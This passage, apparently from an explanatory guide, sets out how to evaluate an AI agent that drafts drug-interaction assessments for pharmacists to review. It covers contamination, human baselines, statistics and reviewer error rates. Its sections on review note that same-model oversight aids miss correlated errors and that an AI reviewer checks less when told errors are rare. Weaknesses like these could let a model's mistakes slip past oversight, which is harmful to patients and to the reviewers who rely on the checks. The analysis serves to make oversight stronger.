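| Agent | 62% | 70% |
| Pharmacists advised by the agent | not tested | 76% |

The agent leads by 12 points without references, but the pharmacists lead by 10 when both have them. With 200 questions, both leads are slightly larger than chance would usually produce. The reversal could happen if the pharmacists knew which interactions to suspect but had forgotten the details, while the agent's model could already reproduce most of the information in the references.

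Someone who compared unaided pharmacists with the fully equipped agent would find a 20-point lead for the agent. That figure mixes two things, and there are two ways to split it:

70 − 50 = 12 (the agent's lead without references) + 8 (the agent's tool gain)

70 − 50 = −10 (the agent's deficit with references) + 30 (the pharmacists' tool gain)

The second line is more relevant to a hospital that has references on every ward. The agent seems better only because the pharmacists had to work without their references.

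| Comparison | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Pharmacists and agent, both without references | Which can recall or work out more unaided |
| Pharmacists and agent, both with references | Which would do the job better alone |
| Either one, with and without references | How much the references help |
| Advised pharmacists and pharmacists with references only | Whether to give pharmacists the agent |
| Advised pharmacists and agent alone | What the pharmacists add to the agent |

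It makes sense to compare an unaided person with an agent that can search only when those are the real alternatives. In an emergency, for example, a pharmacist may have no time to look anything up, while an agent can search in seconds.

### What to match and what to report

A test can be unequal even when people and models have the same references. A pharmacist might read a few pages of a drug label in ten minutes, while an agent could read hundreds. The agent may also be much cheaper. If a pharmacist earns $60 an hour, six minutes on a prescription costs $6. An agent that costs 20 cents per attempt could try the same prescription 30 times for that amount.

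The hospital could equalize time or cost, but to decide who should do the work, it's usually better to let each side work as it would on the ward and report the time and cost. Several other conditions can favour one side.

| Condition | How it can distort the comparison |
|---|---|
| Sources | One side may have a database the other lacks, or a page with the answers |
| Time | A short limit hurts people more, because they read more slowly |
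| Money | A large budget for computing or for medical tests can buy accuracy |
| Attempts | Counting the best of several tries favours whoever gets more of them |
| Expertise | "Human performance" could mean that of a student, a generalist or a specialist |
| Incentives | People who earn a fee per question may rush |
| Practice | People may do badly with a tool because they have never used it before |

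The number of attempts each side gets is easy to overlook. Some benchmarks count a model as right if any of its four attempts is right. It is unfair to compare that score with the score of a pharmacist who gives one answer, and staff on a ward wouldn't know which of the model's four answers to believe. If the model makes several attempts and then chooses one answer itself, the comparison is fair as long as the evaluator counts the resources used by all the attempts.

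*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, covers several of these conditions. It calls for a report to state how many people took the human test, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. The report should also describe any differences between the human test and the AI's. If there was no human test, the report should explain why and offer another point of reference.

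Many reports fall well short of this. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that ask models about images. Only 49 had a human baseline, meaning a result from people on the same test, and only one of those stated how long the people were allowed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports with the STREAM standard and found that they included many of the details inconsistently and left out a few. A reader who sees that a model "beat humans" often can't tell how hard the people tried or what tools they used.

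### Microsoft's diagnostic study

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* that compared an AI system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions, ordering tests and committing to a diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the AI was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians with textbooks and online references were right on 36%, and physicians without them on 22%. On more typical cases from emergency departments, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

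The two results for physicians show why tools matter. If the physicians in the two conditions were otherwise comparable, references added 14 points to their score, and without them the AI's already large lead would have grown from 47 points to 61.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the study in more detail. That version used 304 consecutive NEJM cases, which the journal had selected because they were difficult and instructive. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the study couldn't measure false alarms. An examinee who always suspects something rare would do better on these cases than in a clinic, where most coughs have ordinary causes. The choice of cases also affects the size of the gap. In the 2026 study, the AI did about equally well on both sets of cases, but physicians did 11 points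 better on the emergency cases, so the AI's lead fell from 47 points to 33.

The 21 physicians in the earlier version had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. In practice they would have referred many of these patients to specialists. Nori and colleagues ask whether it is fairer to compare such an AI with one physician or with a whole hospital team. That depends on who would otherwise treat the patient. Microsoft's comparison is quite relevant to a remote clinic with one family doctor. A large teaching hospital would want to see the AI compared with its specialists, and the 2026 study didn't include any specialist teams.

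Nori and colleagues barred physicians from using any outside resources, mainly because the cases and their answers are online. They don't mention giving the AI a search engine either, so it seems to have relied on what its model had learned, which could have included the cases themselves. To check, they held back the 56 most recent cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended, and the AI did about as well on those as on the rest. This is good evidence that the 2025 results didn't come from memorized cases, but weaker evidence for newer models, whose training data may extend past the publication of all 304 cases.

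Physicians had no time limit and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. But the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as they could, which may have encouraged them to hurry.

The earlier version also reported what the tests and visits would have cost at one American health system's prices.

| Examinee | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
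| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO has one model play a panel of five physicians, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and one who objects to wasteful tests. In the last row, several such panels worked on each case and another chose the final answer, so the highest score needed several attempts and about three times the budget. But the version with a budget was right four times as often as the physicians and spent less, so extra money doesn't explain the AI's lead. Measuring only accuracy would have hidden a large difference in cost between o3 and MAI-DxO. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that, across 200 cases, the tests and referrals models recommended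 cost 3.2 times as much as physicians' choices.

(The physicians answered only the 56 recent cases, while the table gives the AI's results for all 304. The AI systems tended to do better on the 56, so this mismatch worked slightly against them.)

The simulation is harder to judge. A language model acted as the patient's file and revealed a finding only when the physician or AI asked for it. If they ordered a test that the published case didn't mention, the model invented a plausible result. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and found none that gave away the diagnosis. Another model, o3, graded the diagnoses, even though it also powered the best-performing version of MAI-DxO. Microsoft's own physicians regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with o3 on only five. In four of those they thought o3 had been too strict, so there is little sign that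 it favoured its own answers.

The information in the file was more complete and consistent than what most patients tell a physician. Physicians also had to work by typed chat and couldn't see how ill someone looked. These conditions probably favored the AI. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) notes that most comparisons of physicians and AI rely on simulated or written cases, which can't establish that an AI is safe or effective with real patients.

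Another study in *Science* came a little closer to clinical practice by testing an OpenAI model on actual cases from a Boston emergency department. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), researchers graded the model's diagnoses at three points between triage and admission, and it matched and often outperformed doctors. But the hospital had already treated these patients, so the AI couldn't help or harm them. Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. That would replace the simulated file with real people, though showing that patients end up healthier would take a different trial.

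### When a model knows more than its user can use

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of what people can do with a model's help, which none of these earlier results measured. Leading models had already outscored experts on written biology tests that included questions about planning and troubleshooting experiments.

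The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the web and 77 to use the web plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had four hours of training with AI models before being assigned to a group. They then worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five practical tasks.

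The main measure was how many people completed a core set of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial couldn't have detected a modest effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Other results weakly suggest a small benefit from AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each task. In a post hoc analysis that combined all the tasks, the estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

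The design is a good model for the hospital because both groups had web access. If the comparison group had lacked it, the researchers could not have separated the effect of AI from the effect of web search. They also blocked AI on the comparison group's computers, and only four of its members reported using any.

A high score on a written test therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's user will do much better at the work. Users have to ask the right questions, recognize bad advice and carry out good advice by hand. The models' frequent wrong answers on one task were also partly to blame. Those models date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones are now available, so a new trial might find a larger benefit. A pharmacist's work involves less manual skill, which should make advice easier to use, but the hospital would still need to confirm this by testing pharmacists with the agent.

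### Whether people and AI do better together

In the hospital's results, pharmacists advised by the agent scored 76%, better than the agent alone but worse than pharmacists who had only the references. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern in a combined analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. MIT Sloan adds that combinations did better when people outperformed the AI on their own.

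The hospital's pharmacists did outperform the agent, and its advice still lowered their score. Some arithmetic shows how. If the pharmacists are right 80% of the time, the agent is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, then

both are right: 0.80 × 0.70 = 56%

only one is right: 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 38%

The pair can therefore reach 94% if the pharmacists always recognize which answer is right. If they toss a coin whenever only one is right, the pair scores 56 + 19 = 75%. They have to choose correctly in more than 24 of those 38 cases, or 63%, to beat the 80% they would get by ignoring the agent. The pair's score of 76% means they choose correctly in about 53% of those cases, which is hardly better than chance.

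Someone writing a report can keep the AI's best paragraph and throw out the rest, but a pharmacist has to accept or reject the AI's verdict. This may partly explain why results differ between decisions and creative work.

Later research on diagnosis is more encouraging. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models on over 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both were more accurate than people alone or AI alone, because the two made different mistakes that tended to cancel out. This is compatible with Vaccaro and colleagues' findings, because pooling separate diagnoses is different from showing one person an AI's answer and asking for a decision. When diagnoses are pooled, the AI can't sway a judgement already made. The hospital could try something similar by having a pharmacist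 and the agent review each prescription separately, and sending any disagreement to a second pharmacist. That would cost more, and it would still miss cases where both made the same mistake.

Pharmacists can perform better with an AI agent than without one, yet still perform worse than the agent alone. The claim that "AI improves performance" therefore means little unless we know whose performance is being measured and what it is compared with.

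### Why the same total can mean different things

Suppose that on another exam the pharmacists and an agent both score 80%. Half the questions are about obscure pairs of drugs, and the other half involve finding a problem in a long chart.

| | Obscure pairs | Long charts | Exam total | Ward, if 80% of cases are like the charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists | 70% | 90% | 80% | 86% |
| Agent | 90% | 70% | 80% | 74% |

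The totals are equal only because the examiner chose an even split. On a ward where most of the difficulty is in the charts, the pharmacists would do much better.

Test designers look for this problem one question at a time. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) defines differential item functioning as a difference in the chance of answering a question correctly between groups whose members have the same underlying ability. In its simplest form,

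log-odds of a right answer = ability − difficulty + shift for the group

If the shift is zero, the question is equally hard for people and models of the same ability. A large shift means something about the question makes it easier for one group.

For models, even translation can produce large shifts. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared English versions of benchmark questions with versions in other languages. On average, 48.3% of the questions in a set of school maths problems and 31.8% of those in the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU showed a significant shift. Across both, the average shift would change a 50% chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. The hospital should therefore be careful about using English results to predict how its agent will handle charts in another language.

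A question that shows a shift may still be a good one. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) analysed 42,180 questions from American school tests in English and mathematics, and found that many words associated with shifts came from minor topics that the designers had included on purpose. For example, if the agent does badly on scanned charts, the hospital should keep those questions unless all the ward's charts are typed.

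Older comparisons of people and AI show how much a total can conceal. *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (2023) found that ChatGPT and students had similar scores on six of the seven skills in a physics test but differed widely on individual questions. Litwin and Parente (2026), in *Performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet Compared to Human Readers*, repeatedly gave an older Claude model 20 NEJM cases. It was right about half the time overall, but that came from nine cases it always got right, ten it always got wrong and one it got right 90% of the time. Among the journal's readers, between 9% and 63% were right on each case. A doctor who asked Claude the same question again would almost always have got the same result, whereas a second reader might well have disagreed with the first. (The readers' figures combine many people, so they don't show whether each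 reader would have been consistent.)

Shifts can also help find leaks. If an agent does much better on a question than its overall score predicts, and people don't, the hospital should check the trace for an answer key. But this only works for questions whose results are unusual compared with the rest. If half the answers have leaked, the agent's overall score will also be too high, so the leaked questions will look less unusual.

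A proper analysis needs many examinees in each group, and a hospital with one agent doesn't have them. Running the agent 50 times gives a better estimate of how that agent behaves, but it isn't equivalent to testing 50 different agents. The hospital can instead sort the questions by type before the test, report a score for each type, and weight the scores by how often each type of case comes up on the ward.

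## A worked evaluation of an agent and its reviewers

The hospital in this section and all its results are invented. Its pharmacists answer doctors' questions about drug interactions with written assessments, and the hospital is deciding whether to let an agent draft them for reviewers to approve. This agent is different from the one in the earlier examples.

The evaluator collects 100 public questions and writes 100 new ones. A panel of pharmacists who have not seen either set before finds the two sets equally hard. The agent then answers all 200 questions under three conditions.

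| Correct answers | 100 public questions | 100 new questions |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 78 | 64 |
| Open web | 93 | 72 |
| Web with copies of the test blocked | 84 | 71 |

A company selling this agent could truthfully advertise a score of 93%.

### From 93% to 71%

On the open web, the agent's tool gain is 93 − 78 = 15 points on the public questions and 72 − 64 = 8 points on the new ones. With copies of the test blocked, search helps about equally with both sets, adding 84 − 78 = 6 points on the public questions and 71 − 64 = 7 on the new ones. Blocking therefore removes 9 of the 15 points on the public questions but only 1 of the 8 on the new ones.

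Even with copies blocked, the agent does 13 points better on the public questions, close to the 14-point gap without tools. Of the six figures, 71% is the best forecast for new cases on the ward, provided those cases are about as hard as the questions.

### How much 100 questions can show

The 14-point lead without tools suggests that the model was already familiar with the public questions. The two sets contain different questions, so the margin of error has to allow for luck in both:

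1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 100 + 0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.12

The 95% interval is roughly 2 to 26 points, so familiarity could account for almost none of the public score or more than a quarter of it. The hospital would need about 620 questions in each set to narrow the margin to five points either way.

The panel's verdict of "equally hard" also applies only to people. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* analysed 22 models on GPQA Diamond and found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

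The simple formula makes intervals slightly too narrow in small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, the usual "95%" intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the formula fails completely because it gives a margin of error of zero.

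Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for *k* right answers out of *n* is approximately

centre = (k + 1.92) ÷ (n + 3.84)

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n + 0.96 ÷ n²) ÷ (1 + 3.84 ÷ n), where p = k ÷ n

The centre of the Wilson interval is the score the agent would have with about two more right answers and two more wrong ones, which pulls extreme scores towards 50%. For 71 out of 100, the interval is 61% to 79%. The difference from the simple formula is small here but large in very small tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports simulations in which Wilson intervals for 15-question tests contained the true score 96% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly redraws questions from the test, did so only 69% of the time.

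### Comparing the same questions

The agent answered the same public questions with and without blocking, so the hospital can compare the two runs question by question. Suppose both runs got 82 questions right, only the open-web run got another 11, and only the blocked run got another two. The remaining five were wrong both times. Questions with the same result in both runs don't help to show which condition is better, so the margin depends mainly on the other 13:

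1.96 × √(11 + 2 − (11 − 2)² ÷ 100) ÷ 100 ≈ 0.07

The nine-point drop has an interval of about 2 to 16 points. If the hospital had ignored the pairing, the interval would have been 0 to 18.

Suppose the agent answered four of the new questions correctly only on the open web and three only with blocking. Blocking then lowers its score by one point, with an interval of −4 to 6. The drop on the public questions is eight points larger, but the interval for this difference is −1 to 17, so the scores alone don't quite establish that blocking hurt more on the public set. The agent's traces are better evidence of that.

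*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons whenever two models answer the same questions, because models tend to find the same questions hard and pairing removes that shared variation. Pairing also works for people. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), pharmacists reviewed 213 prescriptions with and without an AI aid. The verdict was right only with the aid on 33 prescriptions and only without it on two, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

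The hospital can pair its public questions with its new ones only if it writes each new question to match a particular public one. That would be worth doing next time.

### What repeated runs add

The agent answered each question once per condition, and its answers might differ if it were run again. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Runs varied even with the models' randomness setting at zero, because small numerical differences in the computation could change an early word and lead the agent to take different steps.

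The typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. If the hospital's agent varied as much, its score on only 100 questions would have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points (1.5 × √5). Blocking changed its score on the new questions by one point, which is well within one standard deviation.

Averaging several runs reduces this noise, but not the luck in which questions the evaluator wrote. In Miller's notation, the variance of the average score is

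(variance between questions + variance between answers to the same question ÷ K) ÷ n

where *K* is the number of answers per question and *n* is the number of questions. Miller works through a comparison of two models on 198 questions. With one answer per question, the smallest difference the test would detect 80% of the time is 13.2 points. With ten answers it is 7.5 points. Under the same assumptions, even unlimited repeats would only lower it to about 6.6, and after that the evaluator needs more questions.

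Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that variation between a model's answers to the same question is usually the larger source of noise in a paired comparison. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to reach statistical significance. Pairing the comparison and averaging over repeated answers reduces this to two to four points. The hospital should probably run each question five or ten times before it pays experts to write hundreds more.

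Repeated runs also show how consistent the agent is. One of Bjarnason's agents solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run, 52.9% at least once in five runs, and only 15.5% in all five. A reviewer sees one draft, so the average is the right figure for predicting errors. The 15.5% matters if the hospital expects the same answer every time it asks the same question.

### Answers that survive follow-up questions

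With copies of the test blocked, the agent first answers 71 of the 100 new questions correctly. It stays correct through every follow-up on 58 of the 100, with a Wilson interval of about 48% to 67%. On the other 13, it fails at least one follow-up, perhaps because it keeps a ban after the patient's kidneys have recovered.

If each question has five follow-ups, the evaluator has 600 answers but only 100 independent questions. An agent that misunderstands an interaction will probably fail several follow-ups about it. Miller describes the same problem in reading tests that ask many questions about one passage. On one such test, the correct standard error was about three times the standard error calculated as if every question were independent. Counting each new question once, as a pass or a fail, avoids this mistake.

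### Errors that remain after review

Two experts first agree on which drafts from the agent's trial work are wrong. The reviewers then judge 60 wrong drafts and 140 right ones in each condition.

| What the reviewers have | Wrong drafts rejected | Right drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sources | 45 of 60 (75%) | 28 of 140 (20%) |
| An aid built on the agent's model | 33 of 60 (55%) | 21 of 140 (15%) |

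Doctors will see only the approved drafts, so the hospital needs to know what share of those are wrong. If 71% of drafts are right, then

share of approved drafts that are wrong = (0.29 × share of wrong drafts missed) ÷ (0.29 × share of wrong drafts missed + 0.71 × share of right drafts approved)

With independent sources: (0.29 × 0.25) ÷ (0.29 × 0.25 + 0.71 × 0.80) = 0.0725 ÷ 0.6405 ≈ 11%

With the same-model aid: (0.29 × 0.45) ÷ (0.29 × 0.45 + 0.71 × 0.85) = 0.1305 ÷ 0.7340 ≈ 18%

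The choice of score matters a lot, because someone who used the advertised 93% in the first calculation would expect only about 2% of approved drafts to be wrong.

Because all three rates in the formula are uncertain, the 11% could be anywhere from about 6% to 19%, and the 18% from about 11% to 27%. The evidence that reviewers catch fewer mistakes with the aid is fairly good, since the 20-point difference has an interval of about 3 to 37. It is less clear whether the aid made them worse at telling right drafts from wrong ones or only less suspicious. Their d′ is 1.52 with independent sources and 1.16 with the aid, but a test of this size can't reliably detect a difference that small.

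The hospital has reason to distrust this aid. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more of their mistakes when they came from the same developer, had the same underlying architecture, or were more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Buying a better model for both jobs might therefore reduce the number of mistakes but leave a larger share of them for the reviewer to find unaided.

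Reading the models' internal activity may not solve this. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested probes, which infer a model's judgement from that activity instead of its written answer. Pairs of models wrongly agreed on 9.1% of false claims with probes, compared with 13.3% without them. But the rate fell because the judgements were more accurate, and the remaining mistakes overlapped at least as much as before.

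An aid can still be very useful when it checks work that its own model didn't produce. In the trial by Liu and colleagues, where the AI had not written the prescriptions, two pharmacists caught 55% of the inappropriate ones alone and 98% with the aid. Both pharmacists had only a year or two of experience, and the sample contained no clinically significant drug interactions, so the trial can't show how well such an aid would work for this hospital's task.

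### If real errors are rarer or harder to see

About 30% of the drafts in the review test were wrong. On the ward, most questions might be easy, and perhaps only 5% of drafts would be wrong. If the reviewers caught mistakes at the same rate as in the test, about 1.6% of approved drafts would be wrong.

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. About 1% of all the cases the radiologists read had cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in one session, they missed 12%. The odds of missing a cancer were therefore about three times as high when cancers were rare.

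If the odds of a miss rose as much for the hospital's reviewers, they would miss about 51% of wrong drafts, up from 25%. This estimate is probably pessimistic, because a fall from 30% to 5% is much smaller than one from 50% to 1%. Checking a written draft also differs from searching an image, and the radiologists knew that the single session was a study.

Adding reviewers may not help. In a field experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), combining more people's judgements usually reduced mistakes, but it did not reduce misses in one condition where 10% of the cases were targets, because individuals there were already missing more than half of the targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as hard to reduce.

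Real mistakes may also be subtler than those in the test. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers an agent whose code sometimes contained a fault that the automatic checks didn't catch. The programmers fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks (39%), and the rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. After 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. The hospital therefore can't rely on reviewers to feel unsure when they have missed something.

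Medication reviews have subtle faults too. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) tested a model on the records of 277 patients. The model flagged every patient who had a problem, but it correctly identified all the problems and recommended the right action for only 46.9% of patients. It failed to account for the patient's circumstances about six times as often as it got a fact wrong. A reviewer with a drug label can easily correct a wrong fact, but may not notice that a sensible recommendation doesn't suit the particular patient.

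The next table keeps the share of right drafts rejected at 20% throughout.

| Assumption | Drafts that are wrong | Wrong drafts caught | Approved drafts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the test | 29% | 75% | 11% |
| Rarer errors, same attention | 5% | 75% | 1.6% |
| Rarer errors, more misses | 5% | 49% | 3% |
| Subtler errors | 29% | 39% | 24% |

In the third row, only about one rejection in nine would be justified, compared with about three in five in the test. Reviewers who keep finding that the agent was right may begin to check less. Lijo (2026) showed something similar in *Counting the Bandages* with an AI reviewer of AI-written financial briefs. When told that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when told the true error rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs,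 compared with none when told the true rate. The experiment doesn't show that people would react as strongly, but the hospital should be careful about telling reviewers that the agent is nearly always right.

### What the hospital can claim

The evidence indicates that this version of the agent correctly answers about 71% of new drug-interaction questions like ours (95% interval 61% to 79%) when it can search the web but copies of the test are blocked. About 58% of its answers hold up under follow-up questions. Reviewers with independent sources catch about three-quarters of its wrong drafts. If real drafts resemble those in the test, about 11% of the drafts they approve will be wrong.

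The evaluation does not support the stronger claim that the agent understands drug interactions and that human review makes its assessments safe. The agent either answered incorrectly at first or failed a follow-up on 42 of the 100 new questions, and the reviewers missed a quarter of the wrong drafts. The hospital also hasn't tested the agent on real patients' charts.

I expect most hospitals would reject an error rate of 11% for advice that can lead to a fatal overdose, but the decision depends on how often pharmacists' own assessments are wrong. Reviewed drafts might be an improvement if that rate is 15%, but the agent would make things worse if it is 3%, so the hospital should measure it before deciding. The hospital should also count the work of rewriting the roughly 36% of drafts that reviewers using independent sources would reject.

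For now, the agent could draft assessments in a pilot where a pharmacist answers each question before reading the draft. The pilot would show how often real drafts and pharmacists' answers are wrong. To cut the share of approved drafts that are wrong to 5%, reviewers would have to catch about 90% of wrong drafts, or the agent would have to be right about 86% of the time.

The hospital would need much stronger evidence to drop the review. By the formula Lijo uses, it would need about 300 consecutive audited drafts without an error to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong.

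### A one-page reporting list

In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments on draft guidance in early 2026. According to Executive Gov, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and not generalizing beyond what a benchmark was meant to measure. Miller also suggests printing the number of questions beside each score. The list below applies this advice to the hospital's evaluation.

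| What to report | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the agent may draft drug-interaction assessments for approval |
| Agent | Model version, instructions, tools, search limits and test dates |
| Questions | 100 public and 100 new, equally hard for a panel of pharmacists |
| Main score | 71 of 100 new questions with copies blocked (61% to 79%) |
| Other scores | The five from the other conditions, including the 93% |
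| Paired results | Public questions: 11 right only on the open web, two only with copies blocked |
| Runs | One per question in each condition, so variation between runs is unknown |
| Follow-ups | 58 of 100 questions right throughout (48% to 67%) |
| Search audit | Sites blocked, traces checked and treatment of copied answers |
| Reviewers | Number, experience, time per draft and permitted sources |
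| Review results | 75% of wrong drafts and 20% of right ones rejected with independent sources; 55% and 15% with the same-model aid |
| Errors after review | 11% of approved drafts (6% to 19%), and 1.6% to 24% under other assumptions |
| Not tested | Real charts, rare errors, pharmacists' own assessments and later versions of the agent |
| Interests | Who ran and paid for the evaluation, and any links to the seller |
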